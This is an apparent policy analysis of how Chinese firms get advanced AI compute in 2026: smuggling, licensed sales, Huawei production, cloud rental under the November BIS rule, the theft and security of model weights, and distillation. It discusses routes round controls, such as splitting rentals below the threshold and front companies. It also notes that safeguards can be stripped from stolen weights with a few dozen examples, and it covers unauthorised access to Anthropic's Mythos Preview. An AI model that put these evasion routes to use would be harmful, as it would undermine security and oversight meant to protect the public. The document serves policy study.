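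According to Chinese financing documents, the Chinese developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the evidence about its chips.

None of these denials touches the customs records, which include China's own count of what came in.

### Licensed sales

Before January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse a license for any advanced AI chip going to China. On January 15 it began to consider some applications case by case. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. BIS also required that the chips already be on sale in the United States. The law firm Baker McKenzie sets out what an applicant has to promise or prove:

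- The exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power, in that product, as American users do.
- No military user or blacklisted company will get the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and secure the building.
- An independent American laboratory has tested a sample from each shipment.
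- BIS has a list of any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

A buyer that rents out the chips must also keep models trained on them from going to anyone not named in the license. The United States collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country on their way to China. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to license applications for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

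Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions look strict, but most of the promises about users concern what happens inside China, where American officials have little chance of checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that a buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company, and that the line between commercial and military work in China is blurred.

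According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the licensing records that a House committee released in November. They show that companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 by May. Nvidia could sell 75,000 each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies.

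An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, though more memory, so these approvals covered more computing power than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. But the records mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped", and few of the chips reached their intended destinations. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

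By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In August it began to allow some deliveries under its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance of chips outside the mainland. That generally meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

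Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November.

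The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 a chip, about what the Chinese universities paid, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000. Either the figure is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales. If the chips exist, Beijing could let them across the border and add nearly as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

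### Chips made in China

The barriers on this route come earlier, at the factory. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and another company, SMIC, makes them. Making the densest chips requires advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States restricts the sale of these machines to China, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, do not expect China to produce its own until after 2030.

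Huawei got around this barrier for a while by having TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, manufacture the main component of Huawei's AI chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei placed the orders through other Chinese firms, which TSMC failed to check properly. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had received more than 2.9 million of these components in violation of the controls. It put Huawei's output at 507,000 AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and estimated that output would have been much lower without the TSMC components. Many of the chips counted as Chinese in those years were therefore partly a product of diversion too.

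Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip this year is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the H100, which came out in 2022. Multiplying the gap in chip numbers by the gap in speed, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Huawei plans to narrow the gap by making larger chips, using designs that do faster but less precise arithmetic, and wiring thousands of chips together. It also wants to stack layers of circuits, but it doesn't plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia reportedly will. Somala and Bye think Huawei will still be about four years behind in 2030. The controls on manufacturing equipment get less attention than smuggling, but on this evidence they are working better than the controls on chips.

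### What the leak adds up to

Together, the figures give a rough breakdown of the computing power inside China. The 2026 entries are approximate conversions from dollars or chip counts.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips | about 1.2 million | through 2025 | implied by Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | through 2025 | Epoch AI |
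| Smuggled chips | about 620,000 | 2026 | $11 billion, from Nanos and colleagues, at the Super Micro price |
| Licensed H200s on the mainland | about 40,000 | to November 2026 | Grunewald |
| Huawei's production | about 750,000 | 2026 | 1.5 million chips at half an H100 each, from Somala and Bye |

At the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up about 35 percent of the total (19 to 57 percent across Epoch AI's range). Including the 2026 entries raises the share to a little under 40 percent, which is probably too high because the table omits this year's production by Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei.

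Smuggled chips are a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3 percent of the global total, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. If the United States has between half and three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, the chips smuggled through 2025 equal 4 to 6 percent of the American stock. Smuggling has therefore added substantially to China's computing power but has had a much smaller effect on the gap between the two countries.

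The smuggled supply is also much smaller than what Chinese companies would buy if they could. Within weeks of learning that they might be allowed to buy H200s, they ordered more than two million, with about three times as much computing power as smugglers had probably delivered in all the years before. Smuggled chips are also scattered among buyers. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, far too few to train a leading model. The Super Micro case is more worrying because a single scheme on that scale could supply a large training run if its chips went to one buyer.

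## Can a restricted company rent the computing power it cannot buy?

A Chinese company can train a model on advanced chips without having any in China. It sends its code and data to a data center in Malaysia or Japan, runs the training there and downloads the finished weights. The chips stay where the seller lawfully delivered them, so nobody has to smuggle them. Until November 19, 2026, nobody needed a US license for this.

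### Why renting was not an export

BIS built its powers around goods that physically move. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. On this view the sale is not an export, because the customer gets the results of a computation but no machine, code or controlled technology.

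BIS did not change this position when it began restricting AI chips in October 2022. A Chinese company's Singapore branch could therefore rent thousands of chips from a nearby data center without a license, but not freely buy them, as Liu notes in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).

### Who rented what

In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. The B200 is one of the banned Blackwell chips and is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The deal therefore covered the equivalent of roughly 37,500 H100s, nearly as much computing power as all the licensed H200s that had reached mainland China by November 2026.

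The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that INF Tech, a smaller Shanghai company, had secured the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity under contracts of five to seven years. The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds.

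The computing power Moonshot used for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is much less clear. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that K3 scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. If the chips were in Thailand lawfully, renting them was legal at the time. Nobody appears to have published a count of the chips behind K3, so the model is poor evidence of how much computing power renting provides. Moonshot may also have used several sources, including the banned servers it reportedly rents inside China.

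A few days after the accusation, BIS's enforcement staff began to list the countries where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips, along with the countries that have black markets for the chips. Enforcement staff normally look for violations, but renting the chips was not a violation in August.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The South China Morning Post reported the estimate in October, and *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, summarizes that report. BIS had not yet announced its new rule then, so the 2.8 million is probably best taken as a forecast of what Chinese companies would rent without it.

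ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April, gives an estimate close to the figure for 2026. The analyst took the foreign data centers known to serve Chinese companies, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered ones. A simulation that drew values at random from these ranges gave a median of 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The analyst calls the estimate "the mother of all uncertainties", and the largest unknown was a site in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle.

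King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, looked for limits instead. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing power, which left 16 million, then subtracted what American AI developers use, which left 11 million. Further deductions left about 9 million available for rent. This is a ceiling, because Chinese companies don't rent all of it. King's lower figure, 670,000, comes from adding up press reports, and King considers it more likely if the reports are accurate.

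King calculates that renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by about 60 percent. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents more, about a million, but that this would add only about 28 percent, because the institute credits China with far more computing power of its own. They therefore disagree more about how much rented chips would add to China's computing power than about how many chips are rented.

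Chinese companies can probably use chips rented abroad for large training runs, and Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained models this way. A ChinaTalk article doubts that large runs would work, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. But during training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so the distance to the customer hardly matters. A commenter on the article suggested that a likelier obstacle is Chinese law, which restricts sending users' data abroad.

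### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS addressed renting through the license for the chips rather than by declaring renting to be an export. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them to a new user or a new use abroad, now needs a license if they know that the chips are for a data center that will give a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. BIS classifies the data center's customers by their ultimate parent, as it does for sales of chips. It will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some.

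A large amount means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, the TPP of all the chips added together. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard server version of the H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data center therefore reaches the threshold with about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). With Nvidia's later GB300, it takes about 200 chips, fewer than three standard racks hold. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia come to more than seven times the threshold, and Tencent's in Japan to about fifty times.

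**Linked data centers.** An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting its chips between buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centers as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

Whether a seller needs a license depends on what it knows at the time of the transaction. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. Sellers and data centers must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

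If a data center starts serving Chinese companies after receiving its chips, and this takes it over the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license, even if they had no part in the original sale. This requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts.

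Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". If the chips stay where they are and the customer stays the same, there is no new transfer for BIS to license. This weakens the legal basis for requiring a license, so BIS's main threat is to cut off later purchases. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge.

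BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. According to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the exemption depends on monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

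The two requirements overlap. A Malaysian cloud company that orders 500 H100s needs a license because of where it is. An American cloud company building there doesn't need a license based on location, but it needs one if it plans to rent 5,000 of the chips to ByteDance.

### Gaps in the text

Some ways around the rule would be lawful, so detecting them would not be enough to stop them. BIS applies the threshold to each data center or linked group of data centers, not to each customer. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers in Japan and Europe, 7,000 in all, without any provider needing a license. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS might count those sites together, and whether to house Chinese customers' computing separately.

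This gap would be hard to use for large training runs. A run that needs 100,000 H100s would have to use more than 130 sites below the threshold, and the sites would have to exchange data constantly, so they would probably count as linked. Small separate sites are better suited to running copies of a finished model or to smaller experiments. The gap barely exists in the five listed countries, where most buyers without an American parent company need a license even below the threshold.

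The recommender exemption is harder to contain. Companies can use the same chips to rank videos and to train language models, and ByteDance does both. A provider that rents chips to ByteDance for a recommender system would have to monitor what ByteDance runs on them or trust what it says.

The rule also appears not to cover data centers inside the United States. BIS described it as a restriction on overseas data centers, and a chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Texas is never exported. A Chinese company could then, in principle, rent computing power in the United States that it can no longer rent from the same American provider in Johor. This gap could be large, since American cloud companies own about 80 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power, according to King. The chips would at least remain within easy reach of American courts and inspectors.

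US export controls don't apply to chips made without any American technology. Nearly all advanced chips depend on that technology, wherever they are made, so in practice this gap is limited to Chinese chips. Huawei could supply a data center in Southeast Asia, but that would leave fewer chips for its customers in China, and it already makes too few for them.

### Gaps in enforcement

Other ways around the rule are illegal but may still work. The license requirement covers indirect access, so it still applies when a restricted company rents through a Singaporean front. But a provider that makes reasonable checks and is deceived does not have "knowledge", so it has not broken the rule, and the customer keeps the computing power until someone discovers the connection. Similar checks by sellers have often failed to stop physical smuggling. Cloud customers may be even harder to check, because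 a front company needs only an account and a means of payment, not a warehouse or power supply.

BIS also has little information. King believes that cloud providers do not tell the government how much computing power they rent to Chinese companies. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what percentage of their computing power that was, none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. ChinaTalk argues that a similar rule is necessary even to learn how large the problem is.

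Rental is in one respect easier to police than smuggling. A smuggled chip could be in any of hundreds of Chinese server rooms, while a large rented cluster stays in a building whose location, owner and electricity supply are usually known. If BIS discovers a hidden customer, the operator can close the account the same day.

BIS has to be willing to act on what it finds, though. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed blacklisting the company for months. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after the affair became public. The government has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. It is too early to judge whether these measures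 work, because the rule has been in force for 16 days and the deadline for existing contracts is more than two months away.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a license for the rental itself, wherever the chips are and whenever their owner bought them. BIS could then regulate rentals from data centers in the United States and from operators abroad who already have all the chips they want. The act would also settle Stanciuc's doubt about whether an agency with powers over physical goods can police cloud contracts at all.

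The act would permit BIS to write rules requiring providers to verify that their customers are unrestricted or have a license. It would not close any route until BIS wrote those rules.

The two chambers' bills differ in scope. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts cloud services into three kinds:

- infrastructure, where the customer rents the bare machines
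- platforms, where the provider manages the machines and the customer trains or runs a model on them
- software, where the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot

The Senate bill covers only infrastructure services, so a restricted company could still train the same model on the same chips by ordering a managed platform. IAPS therefore recommends covering platforms too. The weakest-link argument is most persuasive here because the two services are near-perfect substitutes and often come from the same provider.

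The House bill also appears to cover software, which would extend BIS's authority to the use of AI models. The government has already tried to control such use without a clear legal basis, when the Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on rules about military and intelligence users and referred to sending or taking the model out of the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to the models, although it is unclear whether the letter, or the law behind it, covered people who only sent questions over the internet. IAPS thinks Congress could use the act to specify what BIS may and may not do here, but warns that an overly broad bill would give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software.

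The Senate had not passed either version by August, and there is no sign that it has since. The November rule makes the act less urgent but not redundant, because BIS issued the rule under its existing authority and can withdraw it the same way, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The case for leaving rental open

The Carnegie Endowment sets out three arguments against restricting cloud access: rental helps the US government see what Chinese companies are doing, preserves the market share of American technology, and gives Washington leverage it can use later.

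The argument about visibility is currently weak, because providers can see their customers' activity but apparently don't report it to the government. It would hold only if they were required to. The argument about leverage is stronger. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip that has been smuggled or sold under license can't be recovered, so a Chinese developer that depends on rented computing power is more exposed than one with its own data center. But this leverage matters only if Washington is prepared to use it, and the developer keeps every model it trains in the meantime.

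Host countries have commercial reasons to object to these controls. The Southeast Asian data center market may exceed $30 billion a year by 2030, and large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Much of that capacity is meant for Chinese customers, under contracts that were lawful when signed. A Malaysian operator could reasonably object that it must now ask Washington for permission to keep serving a customer who has broken no Malaysian law. BIS could address this objection through its case-by-case review, but some restricted companies could then still rent computing power they cannot buy.

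Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others in the industry argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner, and that it is better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies under two policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent through large American providers, the American advantage peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5 to 1 if China's chipmakers struggle and 3 to 1 if they succeed. If Washington instead enforces the rental controls, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses, the advantage reaches 12 to 1 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 to 1 if China's chipmakers struggle and 5 to 1 if they succeed.

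Strict controls do better in each comparison if they don't affect how well China's chipmakers perform, but Huang claims that they do. If strict controls turned a Chinese failure into a success, the advantage in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy, and the United States would have had a wider lead for a few years but lost the Chinese market.

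## What would stolen model weights be worth without chips and staff?

Stolen model weights do nothing by themselves. Their value depends on what else the thief has, such as chips and staff, and on how soon an equally good model is free to download. This weakens the argument that one open path makes the other controls pointless, which people often make with weight theft in mind.

### What the file contains

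A language model breaks text into tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word, and writes its answer one token at a time. A computer chooses each token by turning the text so far into numbers and multiplying them by a long series of tables. The numbers in those tables are the weights. They stay fixed once training ends, so a thief needs only one copy, which works exactly as well as the original.

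The file does not contain the training data, the training code, or records of earlier experiments. It also lacks the separate programs that developers run to screen questions and answers for dangerous content, so a thief can run the model without them. The model's training to refuse some requests is reflected in the weights, but Google DeepMind (2025) warned that anyone with access to the weights can remove most safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen training examples can do this within minutes.

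### The hardware for one copy and for a million users

Chips hold the weights in their own memory while the model runs, so the size of the file sets a minimum number of chips. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". Suppose the file is two terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file alone fills 25 of them. The chips also need room for the conversations in progress, which makes 32 chips, or four standard servers, a reasonable minimum. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 16 of those would be enough. The thief could also shrink the file by rounding off the weights, with some loss of quality.

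Serving many people takes more chips, and the number depends on how many tokens they use. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it produced 168 billion tokens for its users in one day with an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 93 million tokens per chip. If a stolen model needed five times as much computing per token, which is a guess, each chip would produce about 18.5 million tokens a day.

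The table uses that figure, along with 1.4 kilowatts per chip and a price of $30,000, about what Chinese universities paid for restricted chips.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per day | H100s | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | up to 0.6 billion | 32 | 45 kilowatts | $1 million |
| A million people chatting, 10,000 tokens each | 10 billion | about 540 | 0.8 megawatts | $16 million |
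| A million people with an AI agent, 1 million tokens each | 1 trillion | about 54,000 | 76 megawatts | $1.6 billion |

An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it works through long tasks, such as programming, with little supervision. The figures could easily be several times too high or too low, since they depend on the guess about how much computing each token takes and leave out spare capacity for busy hours. But the rows differ so much that the pattern would probably hold.

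Chip controls hardly affect the first two rows. The November 2026 rule applies to a data center serving Chinese companies once it has roughly 758 H100s, and serving a million chat users takes only 540 chips. The third row requires a large data center, but only about 3 percent of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. A big Chinese company could therefore run a stolen model for a great many people, but it would have to take the chips from other work, such as training its own next model. Chip controls limit how widely such a company can use the stolen model, but they don't stop it from using the model.

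### Engineers and the next version

The thief also needs people who can run the model. They have to know, or work out, the order in which the computer should use the tables of weights, and then spread the calculation over dozens of chips without long delays. A leading Chinese developer already does this with its own models, so finding staff would hardly slow it down. A criminal group might struggle, especially if the stolen model had an unusual design, but it could hire someone or adapt free software written for open models.

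A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while its owner goes on to train a better one. To keep up without stealing again, the thief would need to know how the owner improves its models. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), this knowledge, unlike the weights, generally can't be isolated in a single file, because it is spread across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. That makes it hard to steal in full, although someone can pass on parts of it in a short conversation. The report lists 44 ways to attack it.

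A thief is more likely to steal one model than to keep up by stealing every new one. Suppose a thief has a 0.2 chance of stealing each of three successive models, and the attempts are independent. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. The chance of getting all three is 0.2³, or less than 1 percent. Weakest-link logic fits a thief who needs only one of the models, but a rival that relies on theft to keep up has to get past the barriers every time. The attempts may not be independent, though. An intruder who stays hidden in the owner's network, or an employee who keeps spying, could steal the later models much more easily than the first.

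### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well companies guard their weights uses a scale from the 2024 RAND report. Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and defined a security level to match each class. The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 3 should also withstand attackers in classes 1 and 2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the attack |
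|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

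The attacker's budget increases tenfold from level 1 to level 2 and a hundredfold from level 4 to level 5. A company can therefore be safe from nearly every attacker and still be vulnerable to the few governments with the most to gain. Nevo and colleagues thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for data centers at that level, says only that they "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers.

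Most of the protective measures are familiar from other industries. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve each request to access the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. At 10 megabits per second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to transfer, giving the owner time to notice. Other measures keep unapproved software off employees' computers and prevent anyone from saving the weights outside a protected area.

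Anthropic describes this program as defense in depth, and the term fits fairly well here because an outside hacker has to get past the barriers one after another, and each adds work. A hacker who obtains an employee's password still has to use an approved device, get a colleague's approval and move a very large file out slowly. An employee who already has a device and a reason to access the weights has much less left to do.

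Keeping the weights in few places conflicts with selling the model. Anthropic's main models run on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and are also available through its own service. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's summary of the company's later report, Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing power from providers with uneven security.

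### Where the developers stand

No leading developer says it can keep out a determined government. Anthropic protects its most capable models at "ASL-3" on its own scale. The number matches RAND's level 3 by coincidence, but both are meant to stop similar attackers. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, and explicitly excluded governments that target the company and insiders with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic repeated these exclusions in August and added that no developer of leading models could stop such attackers.

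According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, Google DeepMind raised its standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+" in April 2026. This standard takes level 2 on RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a government. Setting the standard doesn't show that the company meets it.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that outside security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The rating came from two unnamed people, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to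 Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. But it matches Anthropic's own account, and a company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company promised to withstand all but a few non-state attackers, and that this promise should cover attacks by insiders at Amazon and Google, whose data centers run its models. An Anthropic employee disagreed, saying that, as they understood it, the company does protect against partners' staff who can reach the machines but aren't allowed to access the weights. Outsiders can't easily settle such disputes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack truly independent audits.

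Better security would cost money, and Rosen told the Financial Times that it could also slow companies' research, because they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The short-lived export control on weights included no such requirement. It restricted where an owner could send the file but did nothing to prevent theft.

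### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed language model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a theft can go unnoticed, and neither a government that stole weights nor a company that discovered the theft would be eager to announce it.

Intruders have got part of the way to stealing model weights. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and reportedly obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors could query it over a network for about two weeks but never reached the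 weights, according to the summary of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They had got past the controls on who may use the model, but not the separate controls on the weights file.

Less closely guarded weights have leaked. In October 2022, intruders stole an image-generating model from NovelAI, a small company, and it spread online. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. Soon afterwards, a programmer ran the smallest version on a laptop. The LLaMA leak shows how quickly a single copy can spread, but LLaMA's largest version was far smaller than today's leading models, so it is weak evidence about who could run one of those.

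### What a free model does to the value of a secret one

A thief gains nothing from stealing a model if an equally good one is free. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so stealing a closed model puts the thief at most that many months ahead of someone using a free one.

Suppose an open model matches each leading model eight months after the leading model's training ends. If someone steals the weights two months after training and needs another month to get them running, they have a five-month lead over open models (8 − 2 − 1). That lead shrinks if the theft happens later or the weights take longer to get running. Models are therefore worth more to a thief before release, which gives companies reason to guard their internal models most closely.

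The lag is uncertain and varies with the task. In the Politico article *'It's a hurricane warning'*, Nickel and Miller (2026) gave the United States six to twelve months at most before China could compete with its newest models. China's developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so this estimate is also a rough guide to how far open models lag. For hacking, some researchers think the lag is already very short. In April, Fortune (2026) reported their view that smaller open models might already do much of what Mythos can. One piece of evidence, from the security firm AISLE, concerned several specific software flaws. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so a small model that can do it may still be much less useful than Mythos to someone planning a whole operation.

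Five months could still be very valuable. According to Mehta, US officials recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Someone who used a stolen model to make a discovery like that would keep the discovery after the model was out of date. A company that used the model to sell a chatbot would gain much less, because its customers would soon want something better.

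Anthropic points out in its August report that stealing weights becomes relatively more attractive as companies check their customers more carefully and make their models harder to imitate. Good open models weaken this incentive, because someone who only needs a capable model can download one for free.

### When 32 chips are enough

Limiting access to chips, the second barrier after the security of the weights, would barely hinder misuse by a small group. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon doesn't need enough chips to serve a million people. On the assumptions in the table, a single copy of the model on 32 H100s could run nearly 600 agents, each producing a million tokens a day, though a small installation would probably be less efficient than DeepSeek's.

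Chip controls can't prevent anyone from getting 32 chips. C4ADS traced more than that to Chinese universities and research institutes alone. A criminal group in Europe or the United States could rent that many from an ordinary cloud company without an export license. Gomes proposes chips that can do only a set amount of unapproved work, but a limit high enough to avoid restricting ordinary businesses would probably also allow one copy of the stolen model to run. The weakest-link view is nearly right for this kind of misuse, because weight security is the main barrier and chip controls add almost nothing to it.

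The theft would still have to justify the effort. A group that can already download an open model and remove its safeguards gains only what the stolen model does better. That gain may be small for writing a phishing email and large for finding unknown flaws in well-defended software. The group also needs things the weights don't provide, such as a laboratory and practical skill to make a biological weapon.

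The people most able to steal the weights are also not necessarily the ones most likely to misuse them in this way. Level 3 security is supposed to stop criminal syndicates, and the attackers who can get past it are mainly governments. A government would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret, since sharing it would give away the advantage and might expose the theft. But it would have to guard the file from its own insiders and from other governments' hackers, and a leak would put the model within reach of groups that could not have stolen it themselves.

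## Does copying a model's answers bypass the other controls?

A rival that can't steal a model's weights can instead distill the model by training its own on the original's answers. This bypasses the security around the weights file and avoids repeating most of the computing that went into the original.

### How distillation works

The imitator collects a large set of questions or tasks, often in a field where its own model is weak, such as programming. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the replies. It then filters out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model, the "student", on the rest.

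During training, the student sees a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more likely. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, it tries to minimize:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

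Here p is the student's probability for each token, given everything before it. The formula uses the teacher's text but not its weights, so anyone who can collect the text can train the student.

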